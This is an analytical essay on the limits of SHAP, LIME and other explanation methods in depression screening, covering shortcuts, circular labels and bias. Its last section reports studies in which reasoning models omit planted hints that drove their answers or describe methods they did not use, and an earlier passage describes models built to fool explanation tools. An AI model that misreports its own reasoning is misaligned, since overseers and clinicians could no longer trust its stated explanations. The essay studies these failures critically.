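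If loss of interest ranks above low mood on a chart, it does not follow that loss of interest matters more in depression, or even that the model relies on it more, though psychologists often want to read charts that way. In *Interpretable machine learning for psychological research*, Henninger, Debelak and colleagues (2025) use simulated examples to show that correlated predictors affect both a predictor's apparent relevance and the apparent shape of its effect. They still consider the techniques useful for people who apply them critically. Lavelle-Hill and colleagues also simulate how correlated predictors affect different explanation methods.

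Applied papers vary in how carefully they handle correlated inputs. *Key predictors of postpartum depression and anxiety symptoms among mothers in Kilifi* uses SHAP to highlight key predictors, but its models include both the number of children and the number of pregnancies, which have a correlation of 0.96, so neither feature's SHAP bar means much by itself. *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States* calls its SHAP-based ranking "invulnerable" to possible correlation among inputs, on the grounds that SHAP averages over all orders, but both calculations above also average over all orders and give different results for A. *Modeling Factors Associated with Smoking Dependence Severity Using Binary Classification-Based Machine Learning* is more careful, and warns readers not to give a physiological meaning to a correlated feature's contribution, or even to its sign.

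### Instability

LIME can produce a different description of the same model each time someone runs it, because each run draws a new sample of altered copies of the case being explained and fits new coefficients. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, 5,000 altered copies cover less than half a percent of the possible cases. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

SHAP also relies on sampling when there are many inputs, though this seems to affect its results less. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's feature rankings generally more stable than LIME's. Rankings from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, were sometimes close to random.

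The values in an explanation can change substantially while the ranking of inputs stays nearly the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations with age recorded as an exact number and with age recorded in bands. In one condition, 94% of cases had a large change in a SHAP value while the predicted class stayed the same, yet the ranking of the inputs barely changed. LIME's ranking changed more when the method was rerun than when age was recoded. The experiment covered one dataset and one recoded input, but test developers often face the same choice between exact scores and bands.

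SHAP values also change with the reference group, so a reader who does not know which group was used cannot tell whether a value changed because the patient changed or because the comparison did. Drawing new reference samples from the same population causes fewer problems. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* recomputed a SHAP ranking 20 times, each time with a new reference sample of 200 cases and a retrained network. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.94, and all 20 had the same top seven inputs. But these rankings were based on averages over a whole synthetic dataset, which can stay stable while the explanations for individual people change.

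Retraining can also produce a different model that predicts just as well. Researchers call a collection of equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If M and A agreed for everyone instead of for 90% of people, three quite different models would give every real person the same score.

| Model | Patient's score | SHAP, independent filling | SHAP, filling from the correlation |
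|---|---|---|---|
| Reads M only | 1 | M 0.5, A 0 | M 0.25, A 0.25 |
| Reads A only | 1 | M 0, A 0.5 | M 0.25, A 0.25 |
| Averages M and A | 1 | M 0.25, A 0.25 | M 0.25, A 0.25 |

Testing accuracy on real patients cannot show which of these models to choose. Independent filling describes each model correctly, so the patient's explanation depends on which one training happened to produce. Filling from the correlation gives a stable explanation, but only because it does not reflect the differences between the models.

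How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that different kinds of accurate models produce different attributions, and cites 2022 work in which SHAP values were unstable when researchers retrained the same kind of network with new random seeds. But *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* found correlations of 0.75 to 0.98 between the SHAP rankings of ten algorithms that predict poor pain relief after surgery. Early pain scores dominated nearly all the models.

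*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a wine-quality dataset for which LIME ranked the same input highest for all 27 models in the set. The paper suggests that the data may have had too little redundancy for the models to rely on different inputs. A depression questionnaire has a lot of redundancy, so this agreement may not carry over to it.

### Disagreement between methods

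For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They accepted different numbers from SHAP and LIME, since the two methods measure different things, but they expected agreement on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

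Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. If two explanations each list five top inputs and share three, their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. If only one of those three has the same rank in both lists, their rank agreement is 1/5, or 0.2.

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply a model's output changes with each input. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes had negative rank correlations, meaning that the two methods tended to rank the facts in opposite orders. For news text, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Explanations of classifiers for interview transcripts may also disagree, as they did for news text, although the text model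 was an LSTM, an older type of network than those in current language models.

Explanation methods can disagree even when each is faithful to the model. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals gave different but correct explanations for the patient with low mood and poor sleep because each method addresses a different question. To choose among them, a person has to know which question she is asking. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

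*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models to make explanation methods agree more. This could help if the resulting models are easier to approximate. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they fill in missing inputs the same way.

### Deliberate manipulation

A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic copies on which SHAP and LIME run a model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, started with classifiers that used nothing but a sensitive attribute, such as race. They trained a second program to distinguish real people from altered copies, and combined the two:

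$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real person} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the discriminatory classifier and ψ is a harmless one that uses an unrelated input. Decisions about real people come from *f*, but the explanation method mostly receives outputs from ψ.

On data about 6,172 criminal defendants, LIME ranked the unrelated input first for every person in the test set, although the decisions depended entirely on race. The attack was less effective against SHAP, moving race out of first place for 84% of defendants when ψ used one unrelated input and for 67% when it used two. The version built to fool SHAP also made the same decision as the original classifier for only 91% of defendants. Later work, including *SHLIME* (2025), has looked for defences against these attacks.

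The example in which M and A always agree shows why the attack is possible. Let *a* be the model's output for someone who endorses M but not A, and *b* its output for someone who endorses A but not M. If the model returns 1 for people who endorse both items and 0 for people who endorse neither, independent filling gives

$$\text{SHAP value of } M = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}$$

Nobody has either of those mixed patterns, so a developer can choose *a* and *b* freely, moving M's value anywhere between 0 and 0.5 without changing any patient's score. An honest developer lets training set *a* and *b*, but the patient's explanation depends on them just as much.

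### What the impossibility theorem proves

A positive SHAP value doesn't necessarily mean that raising the input would raise the model's output, though readers often assume it does. Suppose a model's only input is a sleep-problem score from 0 to 3, and the reference group has equal numbers of people at each score. The patient scores 2.

| Sleep-problem score | Risk in one model | Risk in another model |
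|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 (the patient) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In both models, the patient's SHAP value for sleep is correctly calculated as 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. But worse sleep would raise her risk in one model and lower it in the other, and the SHAP value does not show which.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this, which appeared in a journal in 2024. Choose any value for an attribution and any behaviour of the model near the patient, and some model in a sufficiently rich class has both. So if someone uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling, then

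$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

Sensitivity is the person's chance of correctly recognising one of the two behaviours, and specificity is her chance of correctly recognising the other, each for the model on which she does worst. If she tosses a coin, the two add up to 1.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (SHAP's efficiency condition) and linear, which means that in a model without interactions each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP meets both conditions. The inputs must also be continuous or at least have more than a few possible values, and the reference group must include people whose values are not close to the patient's. The class of models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with simple but different behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can.

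In screening, the theorem therefore covers inputs such as age, the length of pauses in speech and hours of phone use, but not yes-or-no items. Items with four possible answers, like those of the PHQ-9, are borderline, though the sleep example shows that the same thing can happen with them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show whether SHAP works for the models people actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them psychological. They then used attributions to infer whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP's accuracy was close to that of guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

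The theorem does not apply to every model or method, and it does not make SHAP's arithmetic wrong. SHAP and LIME recover the behaviour of a model that is a weighted sum, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. Anyone who can run the model can also answer the question directly by changing the input and looking at the new score.

### When an explanation tells the reader anything

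Günther and colleagues asked what a person learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Their framework starts with all the models that the person considers possible. The patient's score rules out some of these and leaves a set called *F*<sub>predict</sub>. The explanation may rule out more and leave *F*<sub>explain</sub>. They call the explanation informative if

$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(F_{\text{predict}})$$

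*R<sub>n</sub>* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can match random labels on *n* cases. If an explanation leaves *R<sub>n</sub>* unchanged, the models consistent with it are as flexible as before, and the reader has learned nothing substantial about how the model treats other patients. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful but fails this test.

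SHAP explanations are uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. They become informative once the reader knows a limit on the depth, at least when *n* is large enough. LIME behaves much like a gradient, and gradients are informative only if the model's slope is limited and cannot change too quickly. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the smallest change that alters the decision is informative even for very flexible models, because it means that every closer case gets the same decision. Software usually finds a nearby case with a different decision but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. Without that guarantee, a counterfactual is informative only for restricted classes of models.

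Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative when the model is constant within each cell of a known grid and every cell can occur. The PHQ-9 resembles such a grid, with 4<sup>9</sup> = 262,144 possible sets of answers. But SHAP can be "informative" in this sense without revealing much about the model. Their proof uses only the fact that subtracting the SHAP values from the patient's score gives the model's average output, which is little information about 262,144 cases. They show that SHAP adds nothing if two inputs always have the same value and the reader already knows the average, as could happen with M and A.

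Even a doctor who wants to understand one patient's score, and not to reconstruct the model, needs an explanation that is informative about cases near the patient's. Günther and colleagues argue that the methods compute an explanation from the model's behaviour on other cases. The doctor's use of the explanation can also involve other cases. For example, a doctor who discounts a flag because a newborn is keeping the patient awake is assuming that the score would have been lower if the patient had slept well, which is a claim about a different case.

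### What the repairs fix

Grouping treats correlated inputs as one. If M and A form a group, the group gets 0.5 with either way of filling in and in all three of the equally accurate models above. Grouping therefore removes the arbitrary split between overlapping items and much of the instability from retraining. It cannot show which item the model uses, and the same problem returns if the groups are correlated with each other, as mood and sleep would be. Cickovic and Serafino warn that defining meaningful groups can be a research task in itself, but many psychological questionnaires already have subscales that give psychologists a starting point.

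Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic copies, which removes the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, provided that the software estimates the correlations well. *Contextual Semantic Pattern Recognition for Mental Health Monitoring Using ClinicalBERT Transformers* prefers it because sleep quality and stress are related. But conditional SHAP also gave item A credit when the model did not use it, so it is poorly suited to checking whether a model uses a patient's ethnicity. Cickovic and Serafino add that it is hard to scale because it requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together. Causal SHAP requires a diagram of what causes what, which few projects have.

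Reporting uncertainty shows how unstable an explanation is but does not make it more stable. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends giving confidence intervals for each patient's SHAP values, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data. *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of repeat knee injuries, refitted its model 500 times and counted how often each input ranked in the top three or top five. In mental health, *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* compared SHAP rankings across three models of similar accuracy. All three were boosted decision trees, so agreement among them would be weak evidence about other kinds of model. Repetition also cannot reveal a consistent error. With enough data, conditional SHAP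 would give A about 0.2 in all 500 runs.

Restricting the class of models addresses both the impossibility theorem and uninformative explanations. If a developer discloses that the model is a shallow tree, a SHAP value rules out many more alternatives. But Lavelle-Hill and colleagues warn in the supplement to their handbook that a small change in the data can produce a very different tree, so the instability remains. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could instead keep a flexible model and certify that its explanations change only slowly among similar patients. They prove that this makes gradient explanations informative for a much wider class of models, though someone would have to check the certificate.

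The simplest way to answer a question such as whether worse sleep would raise the score is to run the model again with a different sleep score. For the table above, two extra runs are enough. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, as long as its output cannot change too steeply. Correlation between inputs still limits how the result can be interpreted. Someone whose sleep improves will often feel less tired as well, so changing only the sleep score may produce a combination of inputs that no real patient has.

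## When an explanation is accurate but the assessment is invalid

A model may measure the wrong thing even when the developer has solved the problems with correlated inputs and unstable values, and the explanation describes the model correctly. It may have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset without reflecting the condition. A faithful explanation then describes the shortcut, and someone has to recognise it as one. Work on a well-known set of depression interviews shows why that can be difficult.

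### The interviewer's questions

DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews conducted by Ellie, an animated character on a screen. A person in another room controlled Ellie using a fixed set of 191 prompts. The labels come from participants' scores on the PHQ-8. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) therefore treats the task as screening, not diagnosis, and warns that the dataset is small and noisy.

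Several teams had trained models on both sides of the conversation and reported better results than teams that used only the participants' words. They argued that Ellie's questions gave context to the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the questions themselves revealed which participants were labelled as depressed. They trained two versions each of a Longformer (a language model for long texts) and a graph network that links words to the interviews containing them. One version used only the participants' words, and the other used only Ellie's prompts. The training set had 107 interviews, and the evaluation set had 35, of which 12 were with people labelled as depressed.

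They measured performance by averaging the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With only 35 interviews, these scores correspond to nine errors against five for the Longformer, and five against four for the graph network, a difference of one interview. Still, it is remarkable that models given only the prompts did as well as those given the participants' words. When Burdisso and colleagues flagged only the people whom both graph networks flagged, F1 rose to 0.90, the highest anyone had reported on this dataset using text alone.

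Burdisso and colleagues located the shortcut with the graph network's own word scores, without SHAP or LIME. The network computes a probability of depression for each word as well as for each interview. They plotted where words with a probability above one half occurred in each conversation. These words were scattered throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's prompts they were concentrated in a narrow band after the midpoint, mostly where she asked about past mental-health problems. To check this, they retrained the Longformer on half of each interview. Ellie's prompts from the second half gave an F1 of 0.84, the same as the full set, while those from the first half gave 0.60.

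The band exists because Ellie's later questions depended on the person's earlier answers. In one interview, the graph network used only four of her questions and ignored "have you been diagnosed with depression?" Ellie could ask anyone that question, but she asked follow-up questions only if the person said yes. The follow-ups therefore revealed the answer.

If someone had run SHAP on a model trained only on the interviewer's prompts, words such as "therapy" would probably have ranked near the top. That explanation would be faithful to the model, and most clinicians would find it plausible. They would have no reason to object unless they knew that the interviewer had said the word.

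A past diagnosis is evidence of depression, so the model has learned something true. But screening is supposed to find people who haven't been diagnosed yet, and they would not get the follow-up questions. The model would also lose its advantage if the interviewer followed a different script.

Later work broadens the result but also complicates it. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) scored the models on DAIC-WOZ's separate test interviews. The Longformer trained only on prompts fell to 0.53, while the version trained on participants' words scored 0.68. The graph networks scored 0.62 with prompts and 0.59 with participants' words. These mixed results make it doubtful that Ellie's prompts predict depression better than the participants' answers do. Some of the drop from the earlier scores is unsurprising, because Watawana and colleagues had picked the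 configurations that did best on the development interviews.

The effect was stronger in ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers labelled by clinicians' diagnoses. A Longformer trained on the interviewers' words scored 0.98 in cross-validation, compared with 0.79 for one trained on the participants' words. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and the past week. Those topics sound less like a shortcut than therapy does, and a reader could easily mistake a chart of them for an account of the patient's life.

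### Labels that contain the answer

A model can also be invalid because its label comes from the same answers as its inputs. Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, describe this problem in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors define sepsis partly by a score calculated from measurements such as bilirubin and urine output by fixed rules. In a review of 22 sepsis-prediction studies, all but one used such rules to make the labels, and the datasets also contained the measurements. Hagmann and Riezler showed, for the liver and kidney parts of the score, that a model trained on such data reconstructs the rule and the contributions of all other inputs fall to zero. The model is then almost perfectly accurate, but it fails when the defining measurements are missing and cannot reveal anything new about the disease.

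The same thing happens if a developer takes the label from the PHQ-9 total and gives the model the nine items. Suppose the model learns to return the total. With absent items filled in independently, the SHAP value of item *i* is

$$\phi_i = x_i - \bar{x}_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the patient's answer and *x̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average answer in the reference group. A patient who scores 3 for low mood, when the average is 0.5, gets a bar of 2.5. The chart is exactly right about the model, and it lists symptoms that any clinician associates with depression. But it would look the same whether 90% or 10% of high scorers had depression. A ranking averaged over many patients would put first the item on which people's answers differ most, even though all nine count equally towards the total.

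Circularity is often partial. Salimi, Ghahramani and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES*, used data on 37,959 participants in an American health survey to predict a PHQ-9 total of 5 or more. They left out the PHQ-9 items but included trouble sleeping, hours of sleep and daytime sleepiness, and trouble sleeping was the dominant predictor. The PHQ-9 itself asks about sleep and tiredness. Someone who sleeps badly nearly every day and is tired on more than half of days scores 5 without any low mood. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random case above a random non-case, was 0.726 with the sleep inputs and 0.611 without them, where 0.5 is guessing.

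Salimi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 99.9% on a curated sample, against 67.8% for the whole survey population. They built the curated sample by leaving out borderline scores and keeping the people whom a preliminary model classified most confidently. They disclose this and conclude that the model is unfit for clinical use on its own. But a participant's SHAP chart would be the same whichever accuracy figure researchers emphasised.

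Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric validation and predictive efficacy of a comprehensive depression risk model*, excluded all nine PHQ-9 items from a model for 898 Chinese students to avoid circularity, and still reached an AUC of 0.872. But they kept seven insomnia questions and a list of physical symptoms that includes fatigue, so students answered questions about sleep and tiredness twice, once for the inputs and once for the label. They report that physical distress and insomnia mattered more than "emotional items", but the inputs they list for the final models include no question about low mood or loss of interest, so the ranking could not have put either first.

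Predictions from interviews and records can be circular too. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) argues that results are inflated when a language model predicts a depression score from what people said during that same assessment. Predictions from other kinds of speech and writing were weaker, though correlations of around 0.40 are still large by the standards of psychology. A classifier such as CHiRPE, which uses transcripts of a symptom interview, has the same problem if clinicians also based its labels on that interview. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes a model of hypertension risk whose most influential inputs reflected decisions doctors made when they already knew the diagnosis. An antidepressant prescription would be the same kind of input in a model that predicts a recorded diagnosis of depression.

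### How MDscan got its labels

MDscan is a screening tool designed around its explanations. It converts a patient's answers to the SCL-90-R, a checklist of 90 symptoms, into a colour image covering ten conditions, with the individual answers overlaid. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Mental Disorder Screening* (Tutun, Topuz and colleagues, 2024) reports average F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.94 against "prerecorded ground truth". *MDSCAN* (Tutun, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier conference paper, calls the tool a "white box" and reports that it outperformed expert practice by an average of 20%.

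The meaning of these figures depends on who recorded the ground truth and what information they used. *Research Insights*, published by one developer's university, RIT, describes "pre-labeled" data from a Turkish mental health clinic. An RIT news article adds that 500 patients of the Guven Private Health Laboratory answered the checklist. Neither account explains how the patients were labeled.

MDscan's labels probably came from experts reading the same answers that the model receives, though this is an inference based partly on an earlier project with the same lead author. In that project, Tutun, Johnson and colleagues (2023) collected SCL-90-R answers from more than 6,000 people through a web platform called Psikometrist. Three psychiatrists evaluated the answers to identify possible disorders, and their judgements became the labels. Classifiers that received all 90 answers matched the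 psychiatrists about 97% of the time. With 28 questions and some measures of similarity between participants, the best classifier matched them 89% of the time. Loyola University Chicago's *Designing the MDScan Framework for Mental Health Screening* also names Psikometrist as the platform for MDscan's data, and the earlier paper lists the Guven laboratory among its affiliations.

If so, the F1 scores show that MDscan can reproduce a psychiatrist's reading of a checklist. This could save time, but it is weak evidence that the patients had the disorders. Outperforming experts would mean that MDscan agreed with the recorded reading more often than other experts did. The explanations would look sensible whether or not the patients had the disorders, because the people who labeled the data would also have looked for depression in the depression items. The scores would be much stronger evidence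 if clinicians had diagnosed the 500 patients in interviews without seeing their questionnaires.

The earlier paper's list of ten conditions includes hostility, interpersonal sensitivity, and a category of "additional items" on sleep, appetite and guilt. The first two are scales on the checklist and the third is a set of leftover items, and none is a diagnosis in the DSM-5. An explanation can correctly show which answers raised a person's hostility score, but that does not make hostility an illness.

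### "Your sleep accounted for 60% of this prediction"

A clinic might use a SHAP chart to tell a patient what percentage of the difference between her risk and the reference's is due to poor sleep. That percentage depends on the denominator as well as on the reference. Suppose her risk is 0.60, the reference's is 0.10, and the bars are 0.30 for poor sleep, 0.30 for fatigue and −0.10 for regular exercise. Sleep and fatigue then each account for 60% of the 0.50 difference, and exercise accounts for −20%. If the software instead divides by the combined length of the bars, 0.70, sleep accounts for 43%.

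The patient will probably take the sentence to mean that bad sleep caused most of her depression, or that better sleep would remove most of her risk, but a SHAP value shows neither. Circular labels make the mistake harder to notice. If she takes a sleeping pill and her PHQ-9 sleep item falls from 3 to 0, her total falls by three points even if her mood has not changed. Treating the symptom at the top of the chart would then seem to reduce her depression, because the PHQ-9 total includes that symptom.

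Some researchers warn against reading these explanations as causal. *Development and external validation of an explainable machine learning model*, a study of older adults with low haemoglobin, reports sleep time among the top SHAP features but cautions that these features explain the model and provide no new evidence about causes. Liang and colleagues also disclaim causal conclusions, yet one of their stated aims is to identify risk factors and their mechanisms "to inform targeted interventions". A single survey that measured everything at once cannot achieve that aim, even if its chart of important inputs accurately describes the model.

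It would be more accurate to tell the patient that her answer about sleep raised the model's score by 0.30 compared with a named reference group. This wording is harder to misread, but it gives her less to act on.

### Group differences behind clinical inputs

Some inputs look like facts about a patient's health but partly measure her access to care. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have depression. Doctors diagnose 80 of the 100 in one district but only 40 in the other, which has fewer clinics. A model that takes its labels from medical records will learn that depression is half as common in the second district. If its inputs include the number of past appointments, it can also learn that few appointments mean low risk. A depressed woman in the second district then gets a low score, and a chart that accurately explains the score attributes it to her "few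 previous appointments". Her doctor may well take that as a sign of good health.

The shortcut in DAIC-WOZ could have the same effect. A model that relies on questions about whether someone still goes to therapy will tend to give lower scores to people who could never get therapy. Burdisso and colleagues also mention earlier work that traced inflated results on the dataset to gender bias.

Language differences can also make an assessment invalid. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) lists frequent first-person pronouns among the markers of depression that text models use. Spanish speakers usually omit the word for "I" because the verb ending makes it unnecessary, so a pronoun count can reflect the language as well as the speaker's mood. The review cites a study in which models trained on English lost 15%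 of their accuracy on posts in Mandarin or Spanish. Only seven of the review's 35 studies checked for fairness or bias.

Developers often respond by leaving out demographic inputs. Tutun and colleagues removed race, gender and insurer from their earlier system, and an MDscan developer told RIT that using only questionnaire answers "helps to minimize bias". This prevents the model from using gender directly, but groups can differ in how they answer a question even when they are equally ill. A bar labelled "back pain" or "trouble sleeping" will include that difference. Developers still need the demographic data to check whether error rates differ between groups. Salimi and colleagues kept these data and examined performance by sex, age and education.

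### Explanations as a tool for auditing models

Defenders of feature attribution can accept this and still argue that attributions help developers find such faults before a model reaches patients. Some good evidence supports them. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as something the model might use, and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted the model.

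Attributions can also show that a model relies on inputs that obviously should not matter. *Don't Push the Button!* recounts a medical data-mining competition in which patients' ID numbers helped predict who had a malignancy. An ID number cannot be a symptom, so any developer who saw one ranked high on a SHAP chart would investigate.

Hagmann and Riezler propose a more formal test for circular labels. They fit models in which each input, or pair of inputs, makes a separate contribution that can be plotted. They then look for the simplest set of inputs that reproduces the labels almost perfectly, and check that every other input contributes nothing once that set is included. The test also works on a black-box model's predictions and does not require knowing the rule behind the labels. But it tests for an exact rule, so it would not detect the partial overlap between an insomnia questionnaire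 and the PHQ-9.

Snow and ID numbers are easy cases because people readily recognise them as irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user does not know which shortcut to look for. They planted artefacts in datasets so that models trained on them verifiably relied on the artefacts. They then tested feature attributions, descriptions of the model in terms of human concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective at revealing an unknown shortcut, especially one that people cannot easily see, such as a slightly blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated a shortcut in models that did not use one, as conditional SHAP can when inputs are correlated.

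*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a measure of how much an explanation reveals about a model's reliance on a shortcut, whether or not a person would notice. By that measure, explanations often contained such information, but in forms that people tend to miss. Software might therefore be able to find shortcuts by searching explanations automatically, but there is little reason to expect that a developer will spot them by looking through charts.

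Psychological screening seems closer to the blurred-background example than to the snow example. "Therapy", "trouble sleeping" and "few previous appointments" are all visible on a chart, but they sound like good reasons, so nobody has cause to investigate. Burdisso and colleagues used word scores to locate the shortcut, but they already suspected the prompts, and the decisive evidence came from training a model without the participants' words. Salimi and colleagues also learned how much their model depended on sleep by removing the sleep inputs and measuring how much performance fell.

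Some faults lie outside the model. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examined models of Parkinson's disease. In one dataset, apparent accuracy rose from 0.71 to nearly perfect when inputs were chosen by their association with diagnosis across all patients, including those reserved for testing. The paper identified the error by comparing ways of selecting inputs and dividing the data. A SHAP chart of the flawed model would list the chosen inputs but would not show that the test patients' diagnoses had helped to choose them.

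A developer who suspects a shortcut can retrain the model and compare hundreds of cases, but a clinician usually has one patient's chart. The band in Ellie's prompts became obvious only when Burdisso and colleagues lined up all 142 training and evaluation interviews. A clinician reading a single interview would see a few highlighted questions about the patient's psychiatric history, where she would expect the evidence to be.

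## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a screening result in sentences, which clinicians in some studies have preferred to charts. Its rationale might be that a patient wakes at 3 a.m. most nights and has stopped seeing friends, which suggests moderate depression. This rationale is ungrounded if the patient never mentioned her friends, and unfaithful if she did but what she said about them didn't affect the score.

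A rationale can be grounded in the transcript without being faithful to how the model reached its score. A model trained on the DAIC-WOZ interviews might give a high score because the interviewer asked a follow-up question about therapy, but cite what the patient said about her sleep and friends. Every claim would match the transcript, but none would explain the score. A rationale can also be faithful but ungrounded. Another model might mistake a remark about a brother's suicide attempt for one about the patient's own, base its score on that, and give it as the reason.

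### Three ways to produce a rationale

Some systems give their decision before explaining it. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, trained small language models to detect depression in Reddit posts. Each training example contained a post, then the label, then a rationale, so the models learned to write the label first. Because language models write one token at a time, the rationale cannot affect a label that is already written, although it could still correctly describe what influenced the label.

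A larger model wrote ten candidate rationales for each depression post, and GPT-4o scored them on how well they recognised symptoms and fitted the DSM-5. The small models then learned from the best-scoring rationales. For Llama-2, human ratings of professional quality rose to 2.44 out of 3, from 1.96 with ordinary training on rationales. Detection usually became more accurate too. But the selection rewarded text that resembled a psychiatrist's reasoning, regardless of what the small model was computing.

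Other systems write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, a method called chain-of-thought. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) describes this as making the model's logic "transparent by design". The written steps can influence the verdict that follows. But the model's processing of the transcript may already have determined the verdict before any steps are written, or the verdict may depend on a cue that the steps leave out.

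A language model can also turn another model's SHAP values into prose. Kandala and colleagues propose this for mental-health screening, and describe an existing system that does it for suicide risk. In that system, a classifier scores clinical notes, SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and a language model describes the result in the terms of a standard suicide assessment. SHAP may misdescribe the classifier, and the language model may then misdescribe the SHAP values. Kandala and colleagues would also give the language model diagnostic guidelines, which makes it easy to give an input a clinical meaning it did not have. A doctor looking at a SHAP chart might wrongly take the bar for "few previous appointments" as a sign of good health, and a language model could state that interpretation as fact.

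### Whether reasoning models state what drove their answers

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. The answer must depend on the stated steps, so replacing "she sleeps badly" with "she sleeps well" should affect it. The reasoning must also include every critical cause of the answer. The researchers ask for sound logic too, but less strictly, since a model can reason badly and still describe that reasoning accurately.

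Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), which Barez and colleagues report, the question included a suggested answer. The models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Other researchers caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

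Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. A model asked why it flagged someone for depression could similarly list the textbook symptoms, even if they weren't what led to the flag.

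Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main method or a safety claim depended on the written reasoning accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

Reasoning seems to be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) gave eleven models hints that they had to decode, for example by multiplying large numbers or solving a puzzle. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 0.30 for every model and type of hint. Models tended to write out the decoding even when they didn't need to.

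Screening from a transcript is probably a less favourable case, because a cue such as dialect or an interviewer's question needs no decoding. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 publicly downloadable models with cues about what a user preferred. In 28 of 30 comparisons, implicit cues made models more likely to adopt the preference without mentioning it.

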